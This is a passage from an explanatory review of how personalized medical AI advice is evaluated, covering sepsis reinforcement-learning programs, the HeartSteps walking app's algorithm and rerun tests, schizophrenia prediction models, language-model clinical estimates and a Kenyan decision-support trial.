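Suppose the program recommends a slightly larger dose than the best one, and this raises the risk of death from 20% to 21%. Both doses are within the normal range. The doctor can't detect the error from one patient's outcome, because a patient who dies would probably have died on the best dose too, and survival makes the advice look fine. A doctor who treats 100 such patients would expect 21 deaths instead of 20, but chance alone typically shifts the number by about 4 in either direction. Detecting the difference reliably would take a randomized trial with around 25,000 patients per group.

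More expertise would not solve this, because the necessary information is not available. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), by some of the same researchers as the six-case experiment, notes that some sepsis decisions are better than others even though the doctor can't necessarily know which at the time. In the six-case experiment, unaided physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same patient, and most of those choices presumably seemed sensible to the physicians who made them.

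The problem is worse for a program that is meant to outperform doctors, because it has to recommend things they would not have done. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A doctor who rejects whatever looks unusual will block both harmful advice and better-than-usual advice.

### Why agreement with doctors proves little

Developers often report how closely a program's advice matches doctors' decisions. A program that simply copied doctors would match them perfectly and add nothing. For a single decision,

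gain over doctors = share of decisions that differ × average gain in those decisions

A 90% rate of agreement with doctors doesn't show whether a program helps or harms patients. In the other 10% of cases, the program could lower or raise mortality by 5 percentage points, which would lower or raise overall mortality by half a point.

The same objection applies to a proposed "Clinician Turing Test". *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* describes a plan to test whether clinicians can tell a program's recommendations from those of real doctors. The program advises on ventilated patients with sepsis and severe lung failure. Such a test could expose bizarre advice before anyone uses it, but a program would pass if it imitated doctors perfectly and might fail because its ideas were better than theirs.

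Expert ratings are a more careful form of agreement. The panel in the six-case experiment had time to deliberate and did not see the program's advice, so its ratings are probably better than one tired doctor's judgment at night. But the experts' individual ratings were more than three points apart on 28 of the 88 treatments, and they had to discuss those. If the program had found a treatment that works better than experts believe, it would have counted as poor advice.

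### Running the program without showing its advice

In silent deployment, also called shadow mode, a program runs on current patients' data but the staff treating them don't see its output. This can reveal whether the data arrive in time, how often values are missing, and how often the program recommends something dangerous. It poses little risk to patients because it doesn't affect their care.

Silent deployment works best when later evidence can show whether the AI was right. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a hospital program that ran silently and whose findings researchers reviewed afterwards. Later scans or a biopsy can show whether a suspicious spot was cancer, but no later test can show what would have happened on a different dose of vasopressor. Silent deployment therefore gives an evaluator of sepsis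 advice newer records, but doctors still chose the treatments in them, so the problems of off-policy evaluation remain.

Imperial College London planned two studies to bring the AI Clinician to current patients. Its *AI Clinician XP1* describes a first stage in shadow mode at two British hospital trusts and a second that would show clinicians the advice. The study had a planned enrollment of 15, according to Imperial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*. Imperial's *AI Clinician XP2* explains that, in practice, the researchers presented batches of patient data to off-duty intensive care doctors.

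The second study, XP2, would run the program in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants. It was meant to test feasibility before a large randomized trial and was far too small to measure an effect on survival. Imperial College London expected to finish it in June 2023, but the registry entry dates from February that year and lists the study's status as unknown. Neither study's results appear to have been published.

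### What an override log can show

Once doctors see the advice, a hospital can record what they do with it. Zhao recommends tracking how the program presents its advice, how quickly doctors respond and when they override it. A simple count of accepted and rejected advice would miss the partial changes that Sivaraman and colleagues observed. Festor and colleagues used a finer measure in their simulation:

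influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

If a doctor plans to give 200 mL an hour, sees a recommendation of 400 and gives 250, the influence is 50 / 200 = 0.25. Measuring this requires the doctor to enter a plan before seeing the advice, which takes time on a busy ward.

A log of overrides can't show whether the doctor or the AI was right. Suppose a doctor rejects a recommendation for more fluid because she hears fluid in the patient's lungs. Patients with this sign are more likely to die whatever she does, so mortality could be higher after overrides even if every override was correct. This is confounding again, caused by z, the information missing from the record.

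Changes in the log over time are still useful as a warning. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a 2026 study of 16 clinics in Kenya, reports that clinicians lost confidence in a program after it gave poor advice, and ignored many of its beneficial recommendations. A rising override rate could be a sign of a similar loss of confidence. A rate that falls to almost zero could mean that the advice has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it. Repeating the simulator test with doctors who have used the program for months would help distinguish the two.

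### Limits on departing from usual practice

A hospital can also limit how far the program's advice may depart from what doctors do. It might allow only doses that doctors have often given to similar patients, or only small changes from the current dose. It might also have the program give no advice when it has too little data. Zhao regards the distance between a new policy and past practice as a measure of how much of the new policy remains untested.

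Such limits reduce the risk of a disaster and make the policy easier to evaluate, but, as in the previous section, they also reduce the possible benefit. A policy within the limits can still be harmful. If doctors commonly give a little too much fluid, a program that recommends the upper end of their usual range will make the problem worse without looking unusual. A hospital could start with narrow limits and widen them as trials provide evidence.

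### Six steps from old records to routine care

Zhao arranges the evidence for a medical reinforcement learning program as a ladder with six steps. The ladder is one author's proposal, based on a selective review of the literature, but it makes clear how far the sepsis programs still have to go:

| Step | Question | Evidence on sepsis programs |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the program's task match the real clinical decision? | Disputes over four-hour steps and how to score outcomes |
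| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Few matching patients, possible confounding |
| Estimation | Does the policy appear to improve outcomes? | Favorable but fragile estimates |
| Stress testing | Does the result hold up under plausible changes? | Advantage lost in complex cases or with different time steps |
| Prospective study | Does the program help in real use? | Simulations and written cases, but no survival results for the AI Clinician |
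| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | Not yet reached by the AI Clinician |

Later steps depend on the earlier ones and don't replace them. A hospital that runs a program silently for a year still needs to know whether its records contain enough patients who received the recommended treatments. Zhao also asks researchers to state the highest step they have reached, so readers don't mistake a good retrospective score for proof of benefit.

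Human review belongs mainly to the fifth step, where it is part of what researchers have to test. A trial could randomly assign intensive care units to work with or without the program and compare deaths, while logging how doctors respond to the advice. Doctors in a third group of units could get only a prompt to reconsider each treatment plan. If their patients did as well as those whose doctors saw the program's advice, hospitals could get the benefit without the program.

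## HeartSteps: did the phone app's algorithm learn anything about its users?

In intensive care, a doctor can stop bad advice before it reaches the patient. A health app sends its advice straight to the user, and some apps keep changing that advice based on how the user has responded. Two users may soon get very different treatment, either because they really differ or because the algorithm has overfit to a few walks that happened by chance.

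An app can also collect better evidence than a hospital, because its algorithm can choose each treatment at random and record the exact odds for evaluators. HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk, works this way. Its researchers have also checked whether the algorithm's apparent learning could have been chance.

### Five decisions a day

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm for the app's second version, designed for people with mildly raised blood pressure. Users wear a Fitbit and choose five times of day, about two and a half hours apart. At each time, the algorithm either suggests an activity that suits the moment or sends nothing. It never sends a suggestion when the phone's sensors indicate that the user may be driving.

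The outcome is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. On this scale, going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

The algorithm estimates how much a suggestion will help from four facts about the user's situation:

- location: whether the user is at home or work, or somewhere else
- variation: whether the user's steps at that time of day have varied more than usual over the past week
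- engagement: how much the user looked at the app the day before
- dosage: how many messages the user has received recently

Dosage is included because too many messages may annoy people. Each message adds 1 to the dosage, which shrinks by 5% at every decision time, so a message loses half its weight in just under three days.

*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes data from 91 users. In the first week, users only wore the Fitbit. In the second week, the app sent suggestions at random, 25% of the time. The algorithm then took over, with a separate copy for each user. The analysis covers 90 days from the start of the second week, or up to 450 decisions per person.

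### Thompson sampling

An algorithm that always picks the option with the best results so far may stop trying the other one too early, after a run of bad luck. Thompson sampling avoids this by choosing each option with the probability that it is the better one, given the data so far. HeartSteps uses a modified version:

1. The algorithm starts with an estimate of how much suggestions help, based on an earlier HeartSteps study, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.
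2. Every night, it updates both with the user's latest data.
3. At each decision time, it calculates the probability p that the benefit of a suggestion in the current situation exceeds a threshold. The threshold represents the harm that one more message may do to the user's later response.
4. It converts p into a probability of sending the suggestion, which is always between 0.2 and 0.8.
5. It makes the decision at random, using that probability.

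If m is the estimated benefit, η the threshold and s the uncertainty (as a standard deviation), then

p = Φ((m − η) / s)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. The probability of sending is 0.2 if p is 0.5 or less. Above that, it is 0.2 + 1.6 × (p − 0.5), up to the maximum of 0.8.

Suppose the estimated benefit is 0.2 on the log scale (about 22% more steps), the threshold is 0.1 and the uncertainty is 0.2. Then p = Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69, and the algorithm sends the suggestion about 51% of the time. If more data halve the uncertainty without changing the estimate, p rises to 0.84 and the algorithm sends the suggestion about 75% of the time.

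### Why the algorithm may never be certain

The limits of 0.2 and 0.8 make the algorithm less helpful to users. It withholds one in five suggestions even when the data clearly show that suggestions help, and it still sends one in five when they seem to do harm.

In return, the limits keep the data useful for comparing occasions with and without a suggestion. The algorithm makes up to 415 decisions per user over the 83 days it is in charge. If it could send suggestions 99% of the time, a user might have only four occasions without one, which is too few. With a maximum of 80%, there are about 83. The limits also let the algorithm recover from early mistakes and respond if the user's habits change.

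The limits also keep the weights in later analyses small. With inverse probability weighting, as in the ADHD trial, a decision with probability 0.2 gets a weight of 5, while one with probability 0.01 would get 100. Liao and colleagues say one reason for the limits is that such large weights are unstable, although their 2019 design set the lower limit at 0.1.

The limits help less with long sequences of decisions because, as with the sepsis records, hardly any user's record would match a different policy from start to finish. HeartSteps data are therefore much better for estimating the effect of one suggestion over the next half hour than the effect of following a different policy for three months.

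### Randomizing the same person hundreds of times

A micro-randomized trial randomizes each person again at many decision points. It resembles an n-of-1 trial, but the periods may last less than an hour and researchers usually combine the results from many people. The first HeartSteps study, a simple example, followed 37 healthy but inactive adults for 42 days. At each decision point, the app sent a suggestion with a fixed probability of 30%.

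This gave up to 7,770 decisions in total and 210 for each person. Suppose that chance gives the log step count a standard deviation of 2.5 (an invented figure) and that the outcomes are independent. The margin of error for the average effect is then

1.96 × 2.5 / √(7,770 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.12

or about 13% in steps. For one person, the same formula gives 0.74, so a suggestion could double that person's steps and the result might still not be statistically significant. A few hundred decisions sounds like a lot of data about one person, but it isn't when the outcome varies this much.

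Learning is even harder when an effect changes over time. Liao and colleagues report strong evidence from the first study that suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in it, so an estimate of their benefit from the second week may be out of date by the eighth.

Researchers still use fixed-probability trials to prepare for learning algorithms. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes one in which people recovering from heart disease use HeartSteps for about three months. Twice a day, the app has a 50% chance of sending an activity suggestion. Researchers will use the data to set the starting estimates for an algorithm in a later trial and to create simulated users for testing it.

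A micro-randomized trial measures short-term effects. If a suggestion makes someone take an evening walk at six instead of eight, steps in the next half hour go up but the day's total stays the same.

### A pattern that appears without any effect

Ghosh and colleagues plotted the algorithm's estimates for individual users over time, and some of the graphs looked like clear evidence of learning. For one user, the estimated advantage of sending a suggestion rose above zero in the first few days and stayed there. For another, the estimate was mostly positive at times of day when the user's steps had been regular and mostly negative when they had varied a lot.

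To count such patterns, the researchers scored each user by the share of days on which the estimated advantage was above zero. They called a user "interesting" if the score was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Of the 63 users with enough usable data, 18 met this standard.

Ghosh and colleagues expected scores to gather around 0.5 when suggestions have no effect. They would if each day's estimate were independent, but each estimate includes all the earlier data, so chance results from the early days affect later estimates. Over a long period, a simple running average of pure noise has about a 41% chance of spending at least 90% of the time on the same side of zero. The HeartSteps algorithm is more complicated, but a steady line on the graph is still weak evidence that it has found anything.

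### Rerunning the trial 500 times

To find out how often such patterns arise by chance, Ghosh and colleagues simulated the trial with the supposed effect removed. For each user, they first fitted a model that predicted steps from the user's situation and whether the app had sent a suggestion. The differences between predicted and actual steps reflect everything the model doesn't include, such as a meeting or a dog that needs a walk.

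They then set the effect of suggestions to zero and replayed each user's 90 days 500 times, keeping the locations, temperatures and unexplained differences the same. Each time, the algorithm started again from its original estimates and made new random decisions, which changed the data, the nightly updates and its later decisions. Because the suggestions had no effect in these reruns, any pattern must come from when the algorithm happened to send them.

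For the second kind of pattern, they removed only the part of the effect that depended on one feature, such as location. The score was the share of days on which the estimated advantage was higher for one value of the feature than for the other.

| Pattern | Users who showed it | Simulated trials without the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions nearly always better, or nearly always worse | 18 of 63 | About 20% had a more extreme count |
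| Suggestions nearly always better | 17 of 63 | None had as many |
| Suggestions nearly always worse | 1 of 63 | All had more |
| Effect depends on variation | 39 of 60 | None had as many |
| Effect depends on location | 7 of 12 | None had as many |
| Effect depends on engagement | 4 of 43 | Nearly all had at least as many |

In the real trial, 17 of the 18 users with extreme scores were at the high end, which never happened in 500 simulated trials (second and third rows). The simulated trials also produced many users with extreme scores, but far more of them were at the low end than in the real trial. This is probably because the algorithm subtracts a penalty for burdening the user, so a suggestion that does nothing looks slightly worse than no suggestion. It would therefore be misleading to conclude from the first row alone that the 18 users could be a product of chance.

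Splitting the result in two after an unimpressive first analysis does little to weaken the evidence here. Such splits are usually suspicious because they add another chance of a lucky finding, but this result would still be striking if the researchers had tried ten of them. It also held up when they changed the score cutoffs, while the result for all 18 users did not.

The researchers also compared each of the 18 users' scores with the scores from that user's own 500 reruns. For 13 users, the reruns hardly ever produced a score as extreme as the real one. The other five scores could easily be due to chance. If "hardly ever" means less than 5% of the time, about three of the 63 users would pass this test even if suggestions affected nobody. Most of the 13 scores therefore probably reflect a real effect, but nobody can tell which ones.

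The user whose estimates seemed to depend on variation also passed, since a score that extreme appeared in at most one of 500 reruns. But Ghosh and colleagues show two of that user's reruns, picked at random, and one has a score of 0.088. That rerun would have counted as interesting, even though variation made no difference in the simulation.

The designers had expected engagement to matter, and one user's graph, with a score of 0.037, seemed to confirm it. The reruns showed that this could easily have happened by chance, so Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the designers reconsider how they define engagement.

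### Do suggestions work, or do people differ?

The 17 users are good evidence that suggestions increase steps in the next half hour, but they don't show that people respond differently from one another. The simulations removed the effect for everyone, so they can only rule out that suggestions do nothing. If a suggestion raised every user's steps by the same 20%, the algorithm would also estimate a positive effect for many of them, and the real trial would again look very different from the simulated ones.

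Ghosh and colleagues define personalization as learning which action works better for a user in a given situation, and then choosing it more often. By that definition, an algorithm personalizes even if it learns the same thing about every user. But a developer deciding whether each user needs a separate algorithm has to find out whether users differ in which action works better for them.

The results for variation raise the same problem. For most of the 39 users, suggestions appeared to work better at times of day when their steps had been regular. A fixed rule to send more suggestions at those times might do just as well for all of them, and it would work from the first day. To test this, researchers could simulate the trial again with every user's effect set to the group average instead of zero. If the real estimates varied more between users than the simulated ones, that would be evidence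 of lasting personal differences.

The Fitbit trial from the first section leaves a similar question open. Lee and colleagues report that their algorithm sent about 10% more messages about ability than the random group received, and 7% more in the later of the two time slots. Users also rated the ability messages highly. Part of the algorithm's advantage may therefore come from preferences that most users share. The trial can't separate the effect of shared preferences from the benefit of tailoring, because no group received whichever messages worked best on average.

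### What the reruns take for granted

The simulations' reliability depends on the model of how users respond, in which the effect of a suggestion is the sum of contributions from the four features and stays the same for 90 days. The first HeartSteps study gave reason to doubt that the effect stays the same. If suggestions help for a month and then stop working, the model will estimate a weaker effect for the whole period. Part of the real effect will then remain in the unexplained differences, which the researchers carry over into simulations meant to contain no effect.

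The replay also keeps most of the user's circumstances fixed, although suggestions may change them. Someone who gets more suggestions may walk more and open the app more often on Tuesday, and the algorithm uses both facts on Wednesday. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this, but modeling such changes would require far more data on each user.

The reruns also differed from the trial in practical ways. During the trial, some Fitbit data arrived too late for the nightly update, so the algorithm used estimated values, whereas the reruns used the complete records. The rule for converting p into a sending probability also changed partway through the trial for a few users.

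The analysis leaves out 28 of the 91 users, mostly because they were too rarely available for a suggestion or their data were incomplete. Only 12 users had spent enough time both at their usual places and elsewhere to be included in the analysis of location. The strong result for location therefore comes from a small group who may move around more than most people.

The analysis also does not show that the algorithm improved anyone's health. Its outcome was the number of steps taken in half an hour, and it did not compare users of the algorithm with similar people who received suggestions at a fixed rate or no suggestions.

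### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

The reruns test whether an effect exists, but researchers usually also want to know how large it is. Simply comparing average steps with and without a suggestion can give a biased estimate when an algorithm's earlier results influence its later choices, even though every decision was random.

Suppose that suggestions have no effect, and that after each one a user's activity is equally likely to be one point above or below its usual level. An algorithm sends one suggestion and stops if activity is then below its usual level. Otherwise, it sends one more and stops.

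| First result | Second result | Average | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | none | −1 | 1/2 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1/4 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Over many users, the average is −1/2 + 1/4 + 0 = −1/4, so suggestions look harmful even though they have no effect. This happens because a good first result leads to more data, which dilute it, while a bad one stays in the record unchanged.

Limits on the probabilities reduce this bias but don't remove it. If the algorithm sends a second suggestion 20% of the time after a bad result and 80% of the time after a good one, the ordinary average is still −0.15.

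Weighting solves the problem, provided that the algorithm recorded its probabilities. The analyst multiplies the second result by 1/0.2 = 5 if it followed a bad first result, or by 1/0.8 = 1.25 if it followed a good one. If there was no second suggestion, the second result counts as zero. The estimate for each user is

(first result + weighted second result) / 2

Over many users, this averages exactly zero, which is correct. The rare second suggestions after a bad start now stand in for all those the algorithm didn't send. In the original version, the algorithm never sent any after a bad start, so there was nothing to weight. This is another reason to keep probabilities away from 0 and 1.

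An unbiased estimate still needs a margin of error, and the usual formula can fail when options are nearly tied, as it did for Q-learning. Here the tie also affects how much data each option gets. If two messages are equally good and the algorithm sends the one that is ahead 80% of the time, the same random variation that affects their averages also determines which message gets most of the data. A larger trial won't necessarily fix this, because chance still determines which message is ahead.

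One remedy is to split the data into blocks, where the probabilities in each block depend only on earlier blocks. HeartSteps updates its estimates at night, so each day can be a block. The analyst uses the recorded probabilities to estimate each day's effect across all users, then divides it by its standard error. If suggestions have no effect, each daily score averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1, whatever happened on earlier days. The analyst adds up the scores and divides by the square root of the number of days. A total beyond ±1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the daily scores averaged 0.25 over 83 days, the total would be 0.25 × √83 ≈ 2.3.

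This works for a group of users but helps little with one person, who has at most five decisions a day. Small probabilities make any weighted analysis harder. The Fitbit algorithm sent its preferred message 70% or 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random from all 12 options. Any other option could have a probability as low as 0.2/12, or 1.7%, and therefore a weight of 60. The main comparisons in that trial avoid the problem because they are between groups, and the algorithm did not influence who was in which group.

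### Toothbrushes and simulated walkers

Researchers have since used the rerun method to help evaluate Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. A connected toothbrush records each session. According to *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025), the algorithm decides twice a day whether to send a prompt, based on recent brushing, the date and time, and how much the person has used the app. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the main trial had 70 participants, each taking part for 70 days.

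As with HeartSteps, the results were mixed. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) found evidence that in some situations the algorithm had learned when prompts help. In another, the apparent learning was probably chance, because simulations in which prompts made no difference gave almost the same estimates. The developers left the effect on brushing to a separate analysis.

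A larger trial of Oralytics is under way. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists 230 participants and a completion date of September 2027. Everyone gets the toothbrush and an app that records their brushing, but only one group gets the personalized coaching. The trial is a fair test of whether the coaching helps, but it can't show whether personalization contributes to any benefit, because no group gets the same kind of coaching without it.

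Researchers must also decide how to set up the algorithm for each new trial. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that people may delete an app that bothers them, which limits how much an algorithm can experiment. They add that the users and the technology can change a lot from one trial to the next. In the Seattle HeartSteps trials, for example, people walked most around midday. In a later HeartSteps trial with overweight adults in Southern California, which began in June 2020, walking peaked in the morning and late afternoon.

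In *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) use simulated users to try to anticipate such differences. They trained a model on Fitbit-style data from about 1,500 people who had received no suggestions, then on earlier HeartSteps trials, and adjusted it to what researchers knew about the next trial before it started. The simulated users matched real walking patterns more closely than users from simpler simulators did. That makes them a more realistic test for a new algorithm, but Xu and colleagues have not yet shown that an algorithm chosen this way works better for real people.

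### A learning agent inside an n-of-1 trial

An n-of-1 trial normally requires a treatment that stays the same, which rules out advice that changes every day. Meier, Ensari and Konigorski (2023), in *Designing and evaluating an online reinforcement learning agent for physical exercise recommendations*, address this by treating the learning agent itself as one of the two treatments, since its procedure for choosing exercises stays the same even if the exercises it recommends change daily.

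Their planned trial is for people with endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the uterus grows outside it and often causes severe pain. Exercise may relieve the pain, but nobody knows which kind is best for whom. Each patient first tracks her exercise and pain for a week. She then spends two weeks following fixed recommendations based on public guidelines and two weeks following the agent's, in random order. The agent uses Thompson sampling, and its outcome is the change in pain from just before exercise to two hours afterwards.

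The agent has very little data to learn from. In the simulated version of the trial, it chooses among eight exercises of four types, and its model has 11 unknown quantities. If its phase comes first, it starts with data from at most seven exercise sessions in the first week. If the fixed phase comes first, it also has data from that phase's 14 sessions.

Meier and colleagues simulated 100 patients for each order of treatments, under seven sets of assumptions. When the agent's model was correct, its recommendations reduced pain by an average of 11.8 points more than the fixed ones if patients received the agent's second, and 10.5 points more if they received them first (in the simulation's own units). When the type of exercise made no difference, the advantage fell to 5.1 and 4.4 points, respectively. When no exercise worked better than any other, the advantage was zero, as expected.

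These figures show that the agent can learn quickly when patients differ greatly. The simulated patients were designed that way, and an exercise that helped one could easily make another's pain worse. The fixed recommendations followed a set sequence of the same eight exercises, so an agent could do better just by dropping the harmful ones. Meier and colleagues did not simulate patients who all respond in much the same way. For such patients, always recommending the exercise that works best on average would be hard to beat.

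The order of treatments matters more here than in a trial of two drugs, because a drug stays the same between phases but the agent has three times as much data if it goes second. Adding more phases would make each patient's comparison more reliable, but the researchers would have to decide whether the agent keeps what it has learned. If it does, the treatment improves during the trial, but if it starts afresh each time, the trial will underestimate what long-term users could gain.

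We can't learn much about one patient from the five-week version, because its 28 days of recommendations include only one random choice, whether the agent goes first. Endometriosis pain often follows the menstrual cycle, which lasts about four weeks, so a patient's worst days may all fall within one two-week phase. Measuring the change in pain around each session reduces this problem but may not remove it, since exercise could work differently on bad days. Over many patients these effects should cancel, and the average would then estimate how much the agent adds in its first two weeks.

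In a similar trial, Doherty (2024) compared exercise sessions chosen by a learning algorithm with generic ones in 62 healthy adults over 12 weeks, randomizing the type of session each week. The trial measured how satisfied people were with each session, which can be done quickly and repeatedly. Fitness and chronic pain change more slowly, so a trial of the same length would give an algorithm far fewer chances to learn about them.

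## Schizophrenia predictions and chatbot advice: personal recommendations that may not transfer

HeartSteps learns from the person it advises. But most systems that give personal health advice start with little data about the person they advise, so they apply what they learned from other people. Their advice can fail because the new patient differs from those people, or because the system learned to predict something other than a treatment's effect.

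Research on schizophrenia shows both problems. Doctors choose antipsychotic drugs largely by trial and error, so a model that could predict which patients respond to which drug would be valuable. Drug companies have shared patient data from many similar trials, so researchers can check whether a model built on one trial works in another.

### Accurate in one trial, close to chance in the next

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five randomized trials that compared antipsychotic drugs with placebo. The 1,513 patients with four weeks of data included teenagers, older adults, adults in their first episode of psychosis and adults with chronic schizophrenia. A statistical model used 217 variables, such as symptom ratings, blood tests and the assigned treatment, to predict whether each patient would be in remission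 after four weeks.

About a third of the patients reached remission, so a model that predicted "no remission" for everyone would be right about two thirds of the time. The researchers therefore reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that the model predicts correctly. Guessing scores 0.50 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests better than chance |
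|---|---|---|
| The same patients the model learned from | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in one trial, after learning from the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The model scored 0.22 above chance on the patients it had learned from. More than half of that advantage was overfitting, because 0.12 of it disappeared on other patients from the same trial. The score fell by another 0.06 on patients from a different trial. The same-trial score of 0.60 may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried 400 settings and kept the one that did best in that test.

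The same pattern held with other definitions of improvement and with a more flexible model. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that patients may have differed too much between trials, the data may have lacked important facts, or outcomes may depend on details of how each trial was run. They expect even more variation in ordinary clinics.

### Were there too many predictors?

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*. They used 18 placebo-controlled trials, including Chekroud's five, and only 33 predictors: 30 symptom ratings, age, sex, and whether the patient got a drug or placebo. They mixed patients from all the trials before splitting them into training and test groups, so differences between trials could not make the model fail.

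The same type of model scored 0.58 with about as many patients as Chekroud's team had used. When the researchers added 184 columns of random numbers, its score fell to 0.54, the same as in Chekroud's study. Too many useless predictors could therefore explain the earlier failure, although differences between trials may also have contributed.

A combination of five models, trained on 4,384 patients, scored 0.63 on other patients from the 18 trials and 0.68 in three further trials. Hieronymus and colleagues still consider this "far from being clinically useful".

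Models can also transfer between different groups of patients. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, built one model on 594 people with established schizophrenia and another on 323 people in their first episode. Each model predicted whether patients in the other group would be in remission after three months, with balanced accuracies of 0.64 and 0.66.

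The models predicted later symptom scores well, but this is less useful than it sounds. In the group with established schizophrenia, predicted and actual symptom scores after three months had a correlation of 0.68. For the percentage change in symptoms, the correlation was only 0.15. People with severe symptoms at the start tend to have more symptoms than others three months later, so a model can predict the later score with little information about who will improve. Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge that their own model may partly rely on a similar pattern, because patients who start close to the cutoff for remission are more likely to cross it.

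### Who will do well, and who will gain from treatment

Even a model that predicts improvement perfectly may not help a doctor choose a treatment, because it predicts the outcome with treatment, Y(1), while the choice depends on the benefit of treatment, the conditional average effect from the first section. A patient can have a good outcome with little benefit because she would have recovered anyway, or a poor outcome with a large benefit because she would have been much worse without treatment.

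In the 18 trials, 36.4% of patients who completed four weeks on a drug were in remission, compared with 31.1% on placebo. The gap is an imperfect estimate of the drugs' effect, because more people dropped out on placebo. But it is small enough that a model could predict remission fairly well without predicting whom the drugs help.

Suppose that two drugs, A and B, each bring 55% of patients into remission. Half of the patients have mild symptoms, and half have a certain genetic marker:

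| Patients | Remission on drug A | Remission on drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild symptoms | 90% | 90% |
| Severe symptoms | 20% | 20% |
| Marker | 60% | 50% |
| No marker | 50% | 60% |

A model that predicts remission for everyone with mild symptoms, and for nobody else, is right for 85% of patients. It can't help choose between drugs A and B, because they work equally well in both groups. A model that uses the marker to predict who will go into remission on drug A is right only 55% of the time. Yet giving A to patients with the marker and B to the others would raise remission from 55% to 60%.

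Chekroud's score of 0.54 therefore does not settle whether tailoring is useful, and a score of 0.85 would not have either. A better test is Li and Imai's benefit of targeting, which measures whether the patients a model selects gain more from the drug than the others. Researchers could apply it to these trials because every trial had a placebo group.

Outcome predictions can still be useful. Coutts and colleagues suggest that doctors might use them to start clozapine, a drug for treatment-resistant psychosis, earlier in patients who are unlikely to respond to the usual drugs. But this would help only if clozapine works better than the alternatives for the patients the model identifies.

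### How language models revise their estimates

A chatbot can give someone health advice based only on a short conversation. If the person comes back with new symptoms or test results, the chatbot has to revise that advice, often with its earlier answers still in the conversation.

Zeng and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, using the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator. At up to four points during each patient's first 24 hours, a language model estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within the next day. It made each estimate twice, once from the patient's current data alone and once with its own previous assessment added.

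For the main model, Qwen3-8B, seeing the previous assessment made 46% of later estimates less accurate and 30% of them more accurate. The average error rose by 3.6 percentage points, and by at least 0.4 points in each of the other seven models. The results were similar when the main model predicted whether patients would need drugs to raise their blood pressure.

Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data the same and changed only the previous estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points, or about 3 points for every 10. If each update carried over the same share of an error, a 30-point error would shrink to 9 points after one update and 3 after two, so a single bad estimate would soon have little effect.

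An error that recurs at every update is more worrying. When the researchers altered the data to show a patient's breathing getting much worse, the estimated risk rose by 45 points, but an equally large improvement lowered it by only 26. This was partly because many estimates had more room to rise than to fall, but some of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. A model with this bias could be slow to lower its risk estimate as a patient recovers.

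Warning the model that its earlier assessment might be wrong made the average error slightly larger. Another remedy let the earlier assessment influence the model only when clear changes in the patient's breathing supported it. This removed nearly all of the added error, but mostly by ignoring the earlier assessment, which it used in less than 6% of cases.

The study shows a fault that evaluators should look for, but not how common it is in the best current systems. The eight models were fairly small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and the main one was already poor at the task. When one patient would soon need a ventilator and another would not, it gave the first a higher risk only about 55% of the time. The study also tested predictions of patients' outcomes, not advice about what to do.

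### Trials that measured what happened to patients

The strongest trial of a language model in clinical care took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomized 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after three years of training. About half used a tool based on GPT-4o that read their notes during each consultation and offered advice on diagnosis and treatment. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

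Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The two groups of officers saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics, for example 1,088 and 401 at one and 90 and 585 at another. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, rather than slightly higher. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

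The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Five fewer would be a worthwhile gain for a tool that costs four cents per patient, since only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure. But a trial would need more than 20,000 patients, over twice as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain.

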